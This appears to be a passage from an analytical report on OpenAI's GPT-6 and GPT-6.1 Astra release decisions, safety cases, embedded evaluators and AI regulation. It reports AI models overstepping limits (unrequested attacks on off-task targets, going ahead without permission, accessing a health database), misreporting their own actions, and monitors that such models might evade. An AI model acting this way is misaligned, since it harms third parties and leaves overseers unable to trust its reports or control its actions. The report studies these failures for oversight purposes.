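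UK AISI examined this question before the launch, but did not have time to finish its tests of Astra working as an agent. It found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute concluded that such abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but had not tested whether it would.

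### The British result after the launch

OpenAI's main evidence of better behaviour included a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest effort setting, while Astra never attacked it. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures did not prove Astra would behave reliably elsewhere.

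UK AISI gave a reason for that warning on 28 September. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs. The institute had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so these figures do not describe the product customers used.

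The two sets of results can both be right, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose, using invented starting rates, that GPT-5.6 Sol starts an unrequested attack in 63% of runs and Astra does so in 40%. If Sol succeeds in a tenth of the attacks it starts and Astra succeeds in 73%, Sol completes attacks in 6.3% of runs (0.63 × 0.10) and Astra in 29.2% (0.40 × 0.73). A better-behaved model can therefore do more damage, since the owner of an attacked system is mainly concerned with how many attacks are completed. OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned was not enough to show that it was safer without the classifiers.

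### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Greek news site Reporter, summarising the Wall Street Journal, says the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle.

GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it was more likely to exceed its authority. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

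Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". Developers want a model to keep trying when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are intentional. An agent that can't open a file should perhaps look for another copy, but it should not use somebody else's password. Training that rewards persistence could encourage both. Jain's comment is consistent with this explanation but does not establish what caused the fault.

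No report names the person who made the decision. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", because leaders may act without it. OpenAI has not attributed the cancellation to the directors' Safety and Security Committee. Beaumont reported that researchers had raised concerns, which suggests that the objection came from staff and that somebody with authority accepted it.

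### Explanations for the cancellation

The test results are enough to explain the cancellation if OpenAI reported them accurately. OpenAI had justified the September release of a Critical model that was harder to monitor partly by arguing that it behaved better than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, so the company could not make that argument again. In 2025, after a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. That promise would require cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, although Jain does not mention the promise in the quoted remarks.

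The Hugging Face breach and later incidents made the same faults look more serious. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health database. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* cites reports from the same week that OpenAI had halted training of some of its most advanced models over security concerns. These incidents strengthened the argument for cancelling because they were evidence of what can happen when a model exceeds its authority. They also added to the pressure to cancel, since another accident would be far more embarrassing.

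OpenAI announced the cancellation on Monday 28 September, and on Tuesday it joined five other companies in signing President Trump's voluntary accord at the White House. The timing may have been political, since a company that had just given up a launch could more easily claim that it was able to police itself. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also on Tuesday, and the company had used past conferences to present new models, so it would soon have had to explain why this one was missing. These events may explain only the date of the announcement, not the decision to cancel.

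OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it seemed to. It had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon. On the day of the conference, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Having other products to sell makes it easier to cancel one, but it isn't a reason to withhold a better model that is ready.

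Staff had also put pressure on the company in July with a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier", though the quoted explanations for the cancellation do not mention it. Florida's attorney general filed a motion to bar new deployments without outside verification. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its spokesperson said it would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Reporter's Greek text. The motion challenged OpenAI's own judgement that a model is safe enough, which is the part of the process that outsiders can least easily check. A company facing such a demand gains from showing that it sometimes decides against a release.

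The test results best explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept selling GPT-6 Astra. Political pressure, legal pressure and the earlier incidents applied to both models, and the published evidence of weaker monitoring was about GPT-6 Astra. Pressure may still have affected how strict OpenAI's standard for release was. If its agents had not just attacked another firm, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning.

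### Two decisions, five questions

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Were criteria set beforehand? | The threshold was. OpenAI worked out the safeguards for it only when Astra came close | Partly. OpenAI had promised to block launches over deception, but without a published pass mark |
| Were reasons published? | In outline two days before the release, and in great detail on the day | Briefly, through the press |
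| Could those affected answer? | Outside testers could, in limited time. The public had two days and no system card | Researchers could before the decision. Customers learned of it afterwards |
| Could the answer change the decision? | In principle, since OpenAI could delay the release or tighten access | Yes, if Beaumont's account of the researchers' concerns is right |
| Did the procedure bind the decider when that was costly? | Partly. OpenAI accepted delays but read the duty to halt narrowly | OpenAI gave up a launch, but under a standard that outsiders cannot check |

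OpenAI explained the release much better than the cancellation. The GPT-6 Astra system card is detailed enough for critics to challenge the company using its own figures. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has a description of two faults but no measure of their size.

OpenAI could remedy this by publishing the cancelled model's scores on tests the company has already used. In simulated office work, for example, GPT-6 Astra with its usual instructions caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, did so in 8.0%. If GPT-6.1 Astra scored 5%, OpenAI would have rejected a model that behaved better than one it had released less than three months earlier, and its standard for release would clearly have risen. If GPT-6.1 Astra scored 12%, it would have looked bad even by July's standard.

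## Safety cases and outside evaluators: proposals to make release depend on argument

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell how badly the model had scored or what score would have been good enough. A safety case would have included both the score and the threshold. It is a document in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and gives evidence for every step of the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used such documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them too, to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

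### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a top claim about the system. Sub-claims, each supported by evidence, should together be enough to establish the top claim. The case should also record objections, each with an answer or an admission that nobody has found one. Engineers call an objection that would overturn a claim a "defeater". The main part of a safety case is the explanation of why the evidence is good enough, which a system card can leave out even if it lists a hundred test results.

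Suppose the lab in the earlier example wants to release its model without waiting three weeks for the fix. The top claim in its safety case is that releasing now adds less than a 15% chance of a $200 million loss. Above 15%, the wait is worth its cost.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the added chance of the loss would be at most 30% | Tests of hacking ability and a count of known attackers | There may be more attackers. The lab answers that it had already doubled the count |
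| The safeguards would stop at least 80% of these attacks | Fifty outside testers had two days each, and ten got through | Real attackers can spend weeks. The lab has no answer yet |
| Customers will get the version that the testers attacked | Records of every change to the model | None so far |

If all three sub-claims hold, the added chance is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%, well under the 15% limit. To answer the open objection, the lab gives 50 new testers two weeks each, and 30 get through. The safeguards therefore stop only 40% of attacks, and the added chance is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. The top claim fails even though the other two sub-claims are sound. If the safeguards had stopped 55% of attacks, the added chance would have been 13.5%, and the lab could have honestly lowered the 80% in the sub-claim to 55% without giving up the top claim.

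The executive who decides must now wait for the fix and test again, or ask for a new case for a narrower release. If the lab has evidence that limiting the model to vetted partners would cut the 30% to 10%, the added chance would be 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. She could also raise the 15% limit, but only by showing that the original calculation was wrong. If she launches anyway, anyone who reads the file can see that she overrode the argument.

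### Nimrod and Challenger

In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then made offshore operators submit safety cases, and an operator may not run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. The operator must show the platform is safe enough, and the regulator can refuse without proving it is dangerous.

A safety case can still be worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that competent work on it would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss. Most of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years,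 so they treated the work as filling in forms. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them, and to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of reassurance. His findings about QinetiQ matter most for AI companies that now promise outside review, because an independent adviser who doesn't do the work makes a bad argument seem credible.

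On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. They correctly feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail, but they had little data, and seals had been damaged on a warm flight as well as on cold ones. NASA managers criticized the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the objection. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normal practice was to require proof that it was safe.

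The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is thin. Suppose the evidence shows only that a launch would add between a 5% and 25% chance of a loss, and the lab's limit is 15%. Neither side can prove whether the chance is above or below the limit, so the lab waits if supporters of the launch have to prove their case and launches if opponents do. Evidence about new AI models is often this uncertain, so a lab can follow its procedure perfectly and still have settled the outcome when it decided which side had to prove its case.

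### OpenAI's safety cases

On 29 September 2026, the day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. It recommended training that does not reward cheating, stronger containment, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

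By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A failed review therefore stops a model from advancing, but OpenAI runs the reviews itself. It wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which cases the group will see.

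### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, for example, and they report to an authority that can punish the bank.

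Anthropic has three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- **Narrow investigations.** Evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **More information.** Evaluators can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove some confidential material, and they can challenge its redactions in public.
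- **Access like an employee's.** Evaluators have similar publication rights. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include financial and operational independence, according to Clubic. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it meets that requirement less easily than METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments. METR raised commitments of about $71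 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on labs, which give it the access it needs for this work and free use of their models.

The right to publish was the hardest point to settle. In *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both chief executives had endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter demanding independent control of findings,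 broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's terms now nearly meet the first two demands.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

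1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

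The third and fourth layers are the most useful, because an evaluator who reports to a board committee does not have to go through the executives who want to launch. No such channel existed on the night before the Challenger launch. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so a company could satisfy the third layer with the kind of review QinetiQ gave the Nimrod.

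Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left room for later laws that would make the four steps mandatory. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could supply the missing test methods, but its members would again be writing the rules for their own models.

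| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What evaluators may publish | Whether a negative finding stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI allows | Yes, if OpenAI judges the evidence too weak |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors. Labs supply access | Its findings, after narrow redactions | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | What Anthropic approves | No |
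| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear, beyond the planned joint investment | Less than METR, under terms still taking shape | No |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | OpenAI | Unclear | Findings without confidential details, and whether OpenAI made major redactions | No |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | No duty to publish | No, though the board committee must see that problems are fixed |

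An evaluator without a veto can still stop a release by convincing or embarrassing the executives. Only METR's arrangement clearly allows both.

### What outside reviews have changed

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports are the closest thing yet to an outside check on a developer's safety case. In 2025, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times as the two organisations exchanged comments (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating AI research, then an updated one, and expected the company to revise its public report as they had discussed (METR, 2026). Anthropic changed its stated reasons after criticism in these exchanges, but neither review shows that a release decision would have changed.

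Outside testers can also find faults that a company has missed. In October 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. A safety case that relied on that monitoring would have needed revision.

METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The two groups praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know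 their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Objections to relying on arguments

Evidence about AI models is weaker than evidence about aircraft parts. If a model breaks no rules in 300 test runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs), which would mean 10,000 violations a day at a million tasks a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model's behaviour can differ even between tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, behaved much better in OpenAI's test than in UK AISI's. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the safety cases AI researchers have produced so far, judging them against practice in older industries.

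Weak evidence is a reason to write a safety case, because the developer has to judge whether the system is safe enough to release with or without one. Readers of a written case can see which sub-claim rests on 300 runs and ask for more. But the format can make a guess look like an engineering result, so the case should state the uncertainty in each figure and show how it affects the main claim.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that setting out to show a system is safe encourages people to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" would do little about this by itself. A better remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, give it the same access, and require answers to its objections before the release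 decision. Outside evaluators could be that team if they had enough time.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so they propose a common way of describing how much access evaluators have had. METR also worked on AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Such standards could help readers distinguish a thorough review from a brief test. METR's team at Anthropic may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their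 time keeping up with documents, and would treat their work as a pilot.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which limits what others can check. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had judged the redactions in the 2025 report justified on balance, which is useful to readers who trust METR and cannot see the material. Giving evaluators the right to complain publicly about a redaction is a reasonable compromise, because they can warn readers of a gap without revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker.

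Review also takes time. In the worked example, a four-week review that finds nothing wrong costs the lab $40 million and keeps a useful model from users for those four weeks. Evaluators who work inside the company can shorten the delay by starting while the model is still in training, and the company can release the model to a small group while the review of general access continues. Some delay will remain. If a review could never delay a release, that would suggest the company was deciding by its launch date rather than by the safety argument.

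### A legal power to stop a release

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the responsibility belongs to companies. If they are not confident that a product is safe, he said in remarks quoted by ITPro, "then don't release it". But a confident company can be wrong, and most of the harm may fall on other people. Amodei and Florida's attorney general both want outsiders to be able to stop a release.

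In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials, not developers, would choose the tests. But as introduced, the bill would punish a company for refusing the tests, not for failing them, so release would not depend on a good argument that the system is safe. State audit laws don't make release depend on such an argument either. The EU can already restrict models, but it has not required anyone to submit a safety case before a launch.

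A law modelled on the offshore rules would go further by requiring the developer to submit a safety case, which a regulator would accept or reject. The regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they assess. The evaluators could publish their conclusions after removing details that would help attackers. A negative finding would stop the release until the developer answered it or the regulator explained in writing why it was wrong.

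The Fable 5 order, which officials issued without publishing their evidence, shows why many people distrust such a power. A regulator bound by a safety case would have to say which sub-claim had failed and what evidence would restore it. Officials would then have had to answer Anthropic's argument that weaker models could find the same flaws. A regulator could still find a technical pretext for a political decision, so developers would need a quick appeal to someone outside the administration.

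The regulator would also need enough skilled staff, which the American testing centre, CAISSI, does not have. A deadline would protect developers from a slow regulator, but the law would have to say what happens if the regulator misses it. If silence after 30 days counted as approval, the burden of proof would shift back to those who object, since officials would have to find a fault in time. Treating silence as refusal could delay a developer for months because nobody had opened its file. Refusal is the safer default for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release. For a hosted model below the highest danger levels, approval makes more sense, as long as the regulator can still order the developer to switch the model off when new evidence shows that its safety case no longer holds.
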